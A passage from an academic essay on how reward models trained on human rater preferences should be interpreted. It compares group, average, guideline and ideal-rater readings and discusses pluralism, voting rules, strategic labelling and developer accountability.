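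Reasonable people can disagree, for example, about how far compulsory voting changes election results and whether equal turnout is worth a restriction on personal freedom. If every rater were well informed and impartial by any fair test, and they still split 60 to 40, there would be two ideal rankings. The fitted reward would still match neither, so using better raters would not solve the original problem. Coyne similarly considers the evidence model inappropriate where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the question.

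The best reply is that ideal raters who disagree about compulsory voting may still agree about what an assistant should do when a user asks for its opinion. Knowing that reasonable people are divided, they may all judge that it should summarize both sides, and that the arguments for each side are equally acceptable alternatives. On this account, the actual raters' political views have distorted their judgement of the responses.

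If the camps were equal in size, their biases would cancel. With the four responses equally common in the pool, the summary would rank first and A and C would tie. With a 60/40 split, the fitted reward puts A about 0.63 above C. At a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, that gap multiplies the odds of A against C by more than 500, although the ideal rater rates the two equally. Even the summary's first place depends on how common refusals are in the pool, which is unrelated to the quality of the raters' evidence.

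Ideal raters might not all favour the summary, either. Some might hold that a user who asks for a frank opinion deserves one. Coyne points out that whether to answer can be contentious even when the fact is not in doubt. His example is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US presidential election.

### Who describes the ideal

Someone has to decide what counts as informed, impartial and reasonable, and that decision can determine the verdict. In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), a sexual harassment case, a US federal appeals court asked how the letters and invitations at issue would appear to a reasonable woman, because it thought the supposedly neutral "reasonable person" tended to reflect men's experience. The choice of standard could change whether the same conduct counted as harassment.

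A developer that describes the ideal rater has the same power. If it defines a reasonable rater as one who agrees with its researchers, the ideal-rater reading becomes the guideline reading with a more flattering name. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents raters' judgements as independent evidence while keeping control of the outcome. Judges also have discretion when precedent leaves a case open. But a label records only which response the rater chose, while a judge, as Caputo notes, gives reasons that inform later decisions.

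Developers could still test this reading by writing down what an ideal rater would know and care about, then giving real raters the relevant facts, more time and a chance to revise their choices. If the disagreement came from error, the labels should converge. Pharmacists with a reference book would probably converge on the right dose, and premise 3 is false for questions like that. Convergence would not be proof, because people can come to share a mistake, but a lasting split would strongly suggest that the raters are not mistaken about a common answer. There is little reason to expect that more facts or time would bring agreement on the choice between two arguments about compulsory voting, so premise 3 still holds there.

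## Pluralism and accountability under each reading

An assistant that gives one answer to a contested question will disappoint some people. The four readings differ on what the developer owes to raters who disagree and who should be accountable when people object to the result.

### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a language model can be pluralistic:

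- An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
- A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts a particular viewpoint, such as a philosophy or a culture's outlook, when someone asks it to.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

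Overton and distributional pluralism can conflict. Asked about compulsory voting, an Overton pluralistic model would always set out both sides. If the population's answers followed the raters' first choices, a distributionally pluralistic model would argue for one side 60% of the time and the other 40%, and would never give a balanced summary.

Overton pluralism depends on which answers count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues include answers with suggestive but inconclusive evidence, and answers that a significant share of people accept. They suggest that a developer could survey a population, group the replies into distinct positions and set a minimum level of support. If the minimum is 30%, both sides of the voting question qualify, and an argument for one side covers only half of the reasonable positions. If it is 50%, only the majority's side qualifies, and an argument for that side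 is enough. A low minimum risks false balance, where a weak position appears as credible as a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that language models do this poorly.

A single fitted reward can favour Overton pluralism, because one response can contain several answers and raters can judge how well it covers them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites the view that standard training is compatible with Overton pluralism, since longer responses often include a few perspectives. But Sorensen and colleagues warn that people tend to prefer assertive answers, so training could instead discourage it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes using RLHF to teach one small model to present several defensible views.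 An earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another model to merge their answers. If the newer approach works reliably, developers can get Overton pluralism by rewarding it directly in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Steerable pluralism is harder to get from one score. If a user asks a model to argue for compulsory voting, raters can judge whether the response does so, because the request is part of the prompt. But if the user doesn't mention a viewpoint, the fitted reward ranks responses the same way for everyone. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* lists personalized reward models and methods that learn a group's preferences from a few examples as ways around this. Someone still has to decide which viewpoints a model may adopt, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can turn a group's varied opinions into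 a stereotype.

A fitted reward can produce distributional pluralism in a narrow case. Suppose the two arguments about compulsory voting, A and C, are the only possible responses, and the starting model gives them equally often. The fitted reward puts A about 0.41 above C. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 1$, training multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, so the model gives A 60% of the time, which matches the raters exactly. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the model gives A about 98% of the time. When the pool also contains the summary and the refusal, the model doesn't match the raters even with $\lambda = 1$. If the starting model gives all four responses equally often, the trained model gives the summary or the refusal 52% of the time, although no rater ranks either first.

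Some evidence indicates that training reduces distributional pluralism in practice. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions with those of people in several countries, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For American respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 for the original Llama 2 13B to 0.53 for the aligned version, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. GPT-3 changed little on the same questions, and its aligned version came closer to human answers on a personality test. These models are now old, and the comparison covers all the training that turned each model into an assistant, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the fitted reward. It also isn't clear that an assistant should answer questions in the same proportions as the public. Sorensen and colleagues consider matching those proportions useful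 for simulating survey respondents but often undesirable in customer support.

### Choosing whose votes count

On the group reading, dissenting raters are outvoted, which they can accept if the procedure gave them a fair say. It doesn't require any particular form of pluralism, because a group may decide that its assistant should give a single answer. But it does require people to know who voted and how the developer combined the votes, and they can't learn either from a fitted reward.

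*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the choice of voters explicit. The task was to detect toxic comments in a dataset of 107,620 comments from social media. Five people had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and the dataset included details such as each rater's race, gender and politics. A standard classifier learns from the combined ratings. Jury learning instead trains a model to predict how each of the 17,280 raters would score a new comment.

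The person who runs the system then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six conservatives and six liberals. The system draws many juries with this makeup, averages the predicted scores within each one, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the makeup that would reverse the verdict.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design twelve-person juries. The people whose ratings trained the standard classifier were 74% White. The 16 juries that the researchers could analyse had, on average, 2.9 times that group's share of non-White members, and using them changed 13.6% of the classifier's decisions. The changed decisions tended to be about more divisive comments, on which two raters disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest. Most moderators said they wanted diversity or gave more seats to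 the groups that the sample comments targeted.

This is good evidence that the choice of voters matters, but it can't show whether the new decisions were better. The jurors' votes were also only predicted. The real raters never learned about the cases or agreed to serve, so a predicted jury has less authority than a real one. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the method to exclude a relevant group. They want organizations to publish the makeup of their juries so that people can object to it, much as lawyers in the United States can object when the other side removes a juror for an improper reason.

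A developer could apply the same method to the voting question by predicting each rater's ranking and giving each camp six seats. The two one-sided arguments, A and C, would then have equal Borda scores, whereas the original 60/40 split puts A well ahead. Neither jury is neutral, since equal seats protect the smaller camp and proportional seats reflect how many people hold each view. With jury learning, the developer has to choose openly between the two allocations.

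### Choosing the voting rule

The developer also has to decide how to combine the votes. In ordinary reward training, the loss function determines how they are combined. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) classify the logistic loss of the Bradley-Terry model and two other common losses as Borda-like. They also design losses meant to follow other voting rules.

One of these approximates the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the raters' individual choices. For a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

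$$\sigma\!\left(-\frac{r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a small positive number. The loss is close to 0 if the reward ranks the pair as the rater did and close to 1 if it doesn't, so adding it up over all the labels roughly counts the contradictions.

In the voting example, the Borda order (B, A, C, D) contradicts an average of 2.4 of each rater's six pairwise choices, while the majority camp's order (A, B, D, C) contradicts an average of 2. Switching from the logistic loss to the Kemeny loss would therefore rank the one-sided argument above the summary, with the same raters and labels. An engineer could make that change in a line of code without thinking of it as a political decision.

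An and colleagues limit their claims to the best possible fit with unlimited data, so actual training may not reach the intended ranking. They prove that their loss based on the Copeland rule gets the direction of the majority right for a single pair. But when one reward has to fit every pair, this loss gives more weight to larger majorities, while the Copeland rule counts all victories equally, whatever the margin. Even if these losses need more work, their main point holds that developers can't avoid choosing a rule by using the default loss, because the default also implements one.

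### Strategic labelling

Once raters know their labels will determine how a model behaves, some have a reason to misreport their preferences. The Borda count is especially easy to exploit because a voter can hurt a strong rival by ranking it below options with little chance of winning.

When the four responses to the voting question are equally common in the pool, the summary scores 0.667 and A, the majority camp's favourite, scores 0.6. If just over a third of that camp lied about a single pair, claiming to prefer the refusal to the summary, the summary's score would drop below 0.6 and A would win.

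The tactic can also backfire. If each camp thought it was the majority and everyone ranked the refusal above the summary, the refusal would win with a score of 0.667, even though every rater actually preferred the summary.

Other rules don't remove the problem in general. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that any non-random rule with three or more possible winners will sometimes let a voter gain by lying, unless one voter decides everything. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* identifies two exceptions that fit language models, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. One is to hold a separate vote on each pair of responses and count only which one each person prefers, so nobody gains by exaggerating. The other is a random dictatorship, in which the model acts as one randomly chosen participant would want.

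A random dictatorship gives every view a chance in proportion to its support, so it also produces a kind of distributional pluralism. In the voting example, the model would give A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time. No rater could gain by lying, but the model would never give the one response that everyone finds acceptable.

An and Du review "regret", a measure of how much a rule rewards dishonesty, defined as the most a participant could gain by misreporting. Designers of learned auctions train their systems to keep regret low, but An and Du caution that a search for profitable lies can miss some. A rule might therefore pass its tests and still reward a lie the designers didn't try.

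Paid raters probably have little reason to lie about their views on compulsory voting, because they don't know which pairs other people will see and most have no stake in the finished model. If a developer tells a representative group of raters that its decisions will bind the company, as the group reading requires, those raters have a better claim to authority but also more reason to vote tactically.

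### Whether the public should decide

Coyne supports binding public input on political controversies because he thinks that leaving them to a few designers risks elitism and paternalism.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich takes the opposite side in "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2023). He argues that wider participation in decisions about AI is expensive, duplicates the work of existing institutions and can overlook moral problems that participants don't notice. He would rather make the public agencies that oversee technology more democratic. This is a strong objection to asking citizens about every detail of an assistant's tone, but a weaker one for choices no public agency makes, such as whether a popular assistant should take sides on compulsory voting.

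Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov (2025) are sceptical for a different reason. In "Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment", they argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and written constitutions all fail to give people who reasonably disagree a good reason to accept a model's morally controversial outputs. The methods neither show that the outputs are correct nor give them political legitimacy. If Schuster and Kilov are right, better sampling of raters would not by itself make a fitted reward a public decision.

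Developers have tried some forms of public input. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. This was a consultation, since the company then decided which changes to adopt. Coyne points out that a model applying principles gathered from the public, as in Collective Constitutional AI, extends the public's judgements instead of the designers'. This comes closer to giving people authority, but only if the company agrees to follow even the principles it dislikes.

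The people affected could also negotiate standards for a particular kind of system instead of voting on its responses. This approach follows contractualism, the tradition in moral philosophy that judges rules by whether people could agree to them. In T. M. Scanlon's version, a principle must be one that nobody could reasonably reject. Dissenters would then be owed a reason as well as a vote. For example, authors could veto an assistant that copies their stories, even if most users would enjoy the copies.

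Negotiation has practical advantages. People can discuss a standard such as "explain the main positions on a ballot measure" without reading thousands of pairs of responses. Different groups can also use different systems when their choices have little effect on anyone else. Supporters of negotiation accept that actual agreement may be impossible, and suggest asking what people would agree to if they negotiated fairly. But a developer that answers this question on its own is again describing an ideal rater. The standard can be said to represent people only if they or their representatives take part in negotiating it.

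### Counting dissent by its strength

Under the average reading, a dissenting rater's loss counts in proportion to its size. The developer doesn't need anyone's agreement but has to show that the model serves people well, so accountability depends largely on measurement.

This reading favours steerable pluralism, because an assistant that adapts to its users can satisfy more of them. In the admissions example, mentioning the Pell Grant to everyone raises average utility by 3.2 units. Mentioning it only to low-income students raises the average by 4, because no one else has to read about it. But this requires the assistant to know who needs the information. A student who has never heard of the grant can't ask about it, and may have no reason to mention their family's income. An assistant that adapts only to what users request could therefore fail to mention the grant to the students who would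 benefit most.

When everyone has to share one answer, the developer must decide how much to care about an unequal result. Sorensen and colleagues propose tests that measure each person's utility separately and then combine the results with an explicit formula. One option, for $n$ people with utilities $u_1, \ldots, u_n$, is

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

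where $\alpha$ sets how much the formula penalizes inequality. (At $\alpha = 1$, the geometric mean replaces it.) With $\alpha = 0$ the result is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the utility of the worst-off person.

In the earlier version of the voting example where the summary is worth 0.55 to every rater, the one-sided argument A has a higher average, at 0.6. But the summary scores higher once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.15, so even a slight dislike of inequality protects the 40% who would get nothing from A. A developer who chooses $\alpha$ openly can defend that choice. Training an ordinary fitted reward involves no such choice, and the developer may not know how unequal the result is.

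The developer has to answer for these results because it chose whom to ask, what to ask, the scale and the formula, while raters only reported which responses they preferred. An average can hide a group that does badly, so the developer should publish results for separate groups. The claim that people are satisfied on average is easier to check than the claim that a group has made a decision, since independent researchers can survey the model's users and compare the model with alternatives.

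### Overruling dissent

Under the guideline reading, the developer can overrule any rater who disagrees with it, and the raters' diversity has no value in itself. Coyne expects raters on this reading to resemble the designers, because similar people are more likely to make the same judgements.

The finished assistant can still be pluralistic if the policy requires it, as when the company instructs raters to inform users without taking a side. A policy can also require a model to follow the viewpoint a user specifies. But this pluralism is a product feature that the company can withdraw, and dissenting raters have no part in that decision.

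In return, the company is clearly responsible when raters merely apply its policy. Coyne notes that if raters instead supply independent evidence or have authority, developers gain at least some grounds for not interfering with their judgements, and responsibility spreads. He thinks keeping responsibility with the company can be desirable, because otherwise there might be no one to answer for a harmful response. A user who objects to the assistant's neutrality can complain to the company that required it.

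Coyne also thinks developers have a legitimate interest in how their products respond, though this interest counts for less on political questions than on tone.

Outsiders can't always tell from a model's answers whether it follows the stated policy. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how language models made decisions for different organizations. In one domain, the models' decisions were similarly accurate, but the models differed widely in how well their reasoning followed the organization's values. A model might, for instance, approve the same loans as a bank's officers while relying on considerations the bank rejects. A developer that claims to have trained a model to follow its guidelines therefore needs to test how the model decides as well as what it decides. The developer also has to publish the guidelines in enough detail for others to judge them.

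### Treating dissent as error

Under the ideal-rater reading, disagreement is a sign that someone has made a mistake. On a contested question, a reasonable objection can therefore count as a defect in the data.

Overton pluralism limits this risk. Raters who disagree about compulsory voting may still agree on which positions a fair answer should include. If the developer asks them to judge that, a single fitted reward can represent their shared judgement without settling which side is right. But the definition of "reasonable" by Sorensen and colleagues would need tightening, because a belief with little evidence behind it can qualify if many people hold it. An informed and impartial rater would not include it merely for that reason.

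On this reading, raters are responsible for the care and honesty of their judgements, as expert witnesses are, and the developer is responsible for choosing the raters and defining what an ideal rater would value. To defend the result, the developer has to show that its raters were likely to be right, by testing them on questions with known answers where it can. It can't rely on the judgements of raters who had five minutes to assess a claim that takes an hour to check.

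### Matching the procedure to the claim

A developer who adopts one of these readings should also collect labels in a way that fits it. Coyne explains what each of his three roles for raters implies for choosing, instructing and checking them and for combining their labels. He has no separate role for measuring average satisfaction, but his advice on measuring a community's preferences is the closest match.

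| Reading | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | A random, representative sample | What the system should be allowed to do | Don't require agreement with designers or other raters | By a rule that is fair and legitimate |
| Average | A sample that reflects the population | What the community prefers | Don't require agreement with designers or other raters | Keep the share who chose each response |
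| Guideline | People who judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy | Compare them with the designers' labels and with each other | Usually one verdict per pair |
| Ideal-rater | People with relevant knowledge | What is true, given what they know | See whether informed raters agree | Usually one verdict per pair |

Coyne's advice isn't enough for the average reading, because the share of people who chose a response doesn't measure how strongly they felt. The table still shows why a developer can't apply whichever reading it likes to an existing dataset. For example, removing raters who disagree makes sense when they are applying a policy but works against an attempt to measure a population's opinion.

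Coyne calls a procedure self-defeating when its parts work against one another in this way, and he finds minor cases in well-known projects. OpenAI mostly used InstructGPT's raters to extend its own judgements, but it also asked candidates how well they could identify speech sensitive for different groups, which suggests it wanted their independent knowledge. Anthropic mostly left raters to their own judgement, but it discussed hard cases with them in a shared channel, which could make their answers less independent. Some combinations of roles are reasonable. A legal jury, for example, has authority partly because it tends to find the truth and partly because its members are ordinary citizens chosen by lot.

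Coyne mainly recommends using separate procedures for separate qualities. A company could set the assistant's tone itself, ask pharmacists about doses, survey a community about offensive language and give a representative group control over political neutrality. This would cost more than pooling all the labels. It also leaves open how much each quality should count when two conflict, though fitting a single reward settles that question only implicitly. Coyne suggests choosing who resolves these conflicts in the same way, by asking whether they call for the company's judgement, evidence or a decision by people with authority.

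The most serious failure for public accountability is what Coyne calls misattribution, which occurs when a developer's public account of its training is inconsistent or doesn't match the procedure it used. A company might credit the public with a decision after writing the instructions, screening the raters and choosing the voting rule itself. If the model then causes harm, the company appears to share the blame with the public even though it made most of the decisions. Coyne doesn't accuse any particular developer of doing this deliberately, and a misleading description can be an honest mistake.

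The label "aligned with human preferences" can mislead people even when a developer publishes accurate details elsewhere. Ouyang and colleagues described the researchers' influence on InstructGPT, but someone who sees only the label would not learn about it. The label also makes it hard to know where to direct a complaint, because it doesn't identify anyone who can explain or change a decision.

The table below gives more precise claims, each of which is true only if the developer followed the corresponding procedure. A developer that used different procedures for different qualities would need to make several claims.

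| Reading | What happens to dissent | Who answers for the result | What the developer must disclose | What it could truthfully claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Dissenters lose the vote but have a fair say in it | The group for its decision, and the developer for running the process fairly | Who voted, the comparison pool, the voting rule and any result it overruled | "A representative sample of this population chose this behaviour under rules it accepted." |
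| Average | Each person's loss counts according to its size | The developer | The people and question, how it measured satisfaction, and the results for each group | "On average, this model satisfies people in this population better than these alternatives." |
| Guideline | The developer overrules it | The developer | The guidelines, the screening of raters, the labels it changed, and tests of whether the model follows the guidelines | "We trained this model to follow our guidelines." |
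| Ideal-rater | The developer treats it as error unless the dissenters are better informed | The raters for their judgements, and the developer for choosing them and defining the standard | The standard, the raters' qualifications, and their accuracy on questions with known answers | "Qualified raters judged responses like these best by this standard." |
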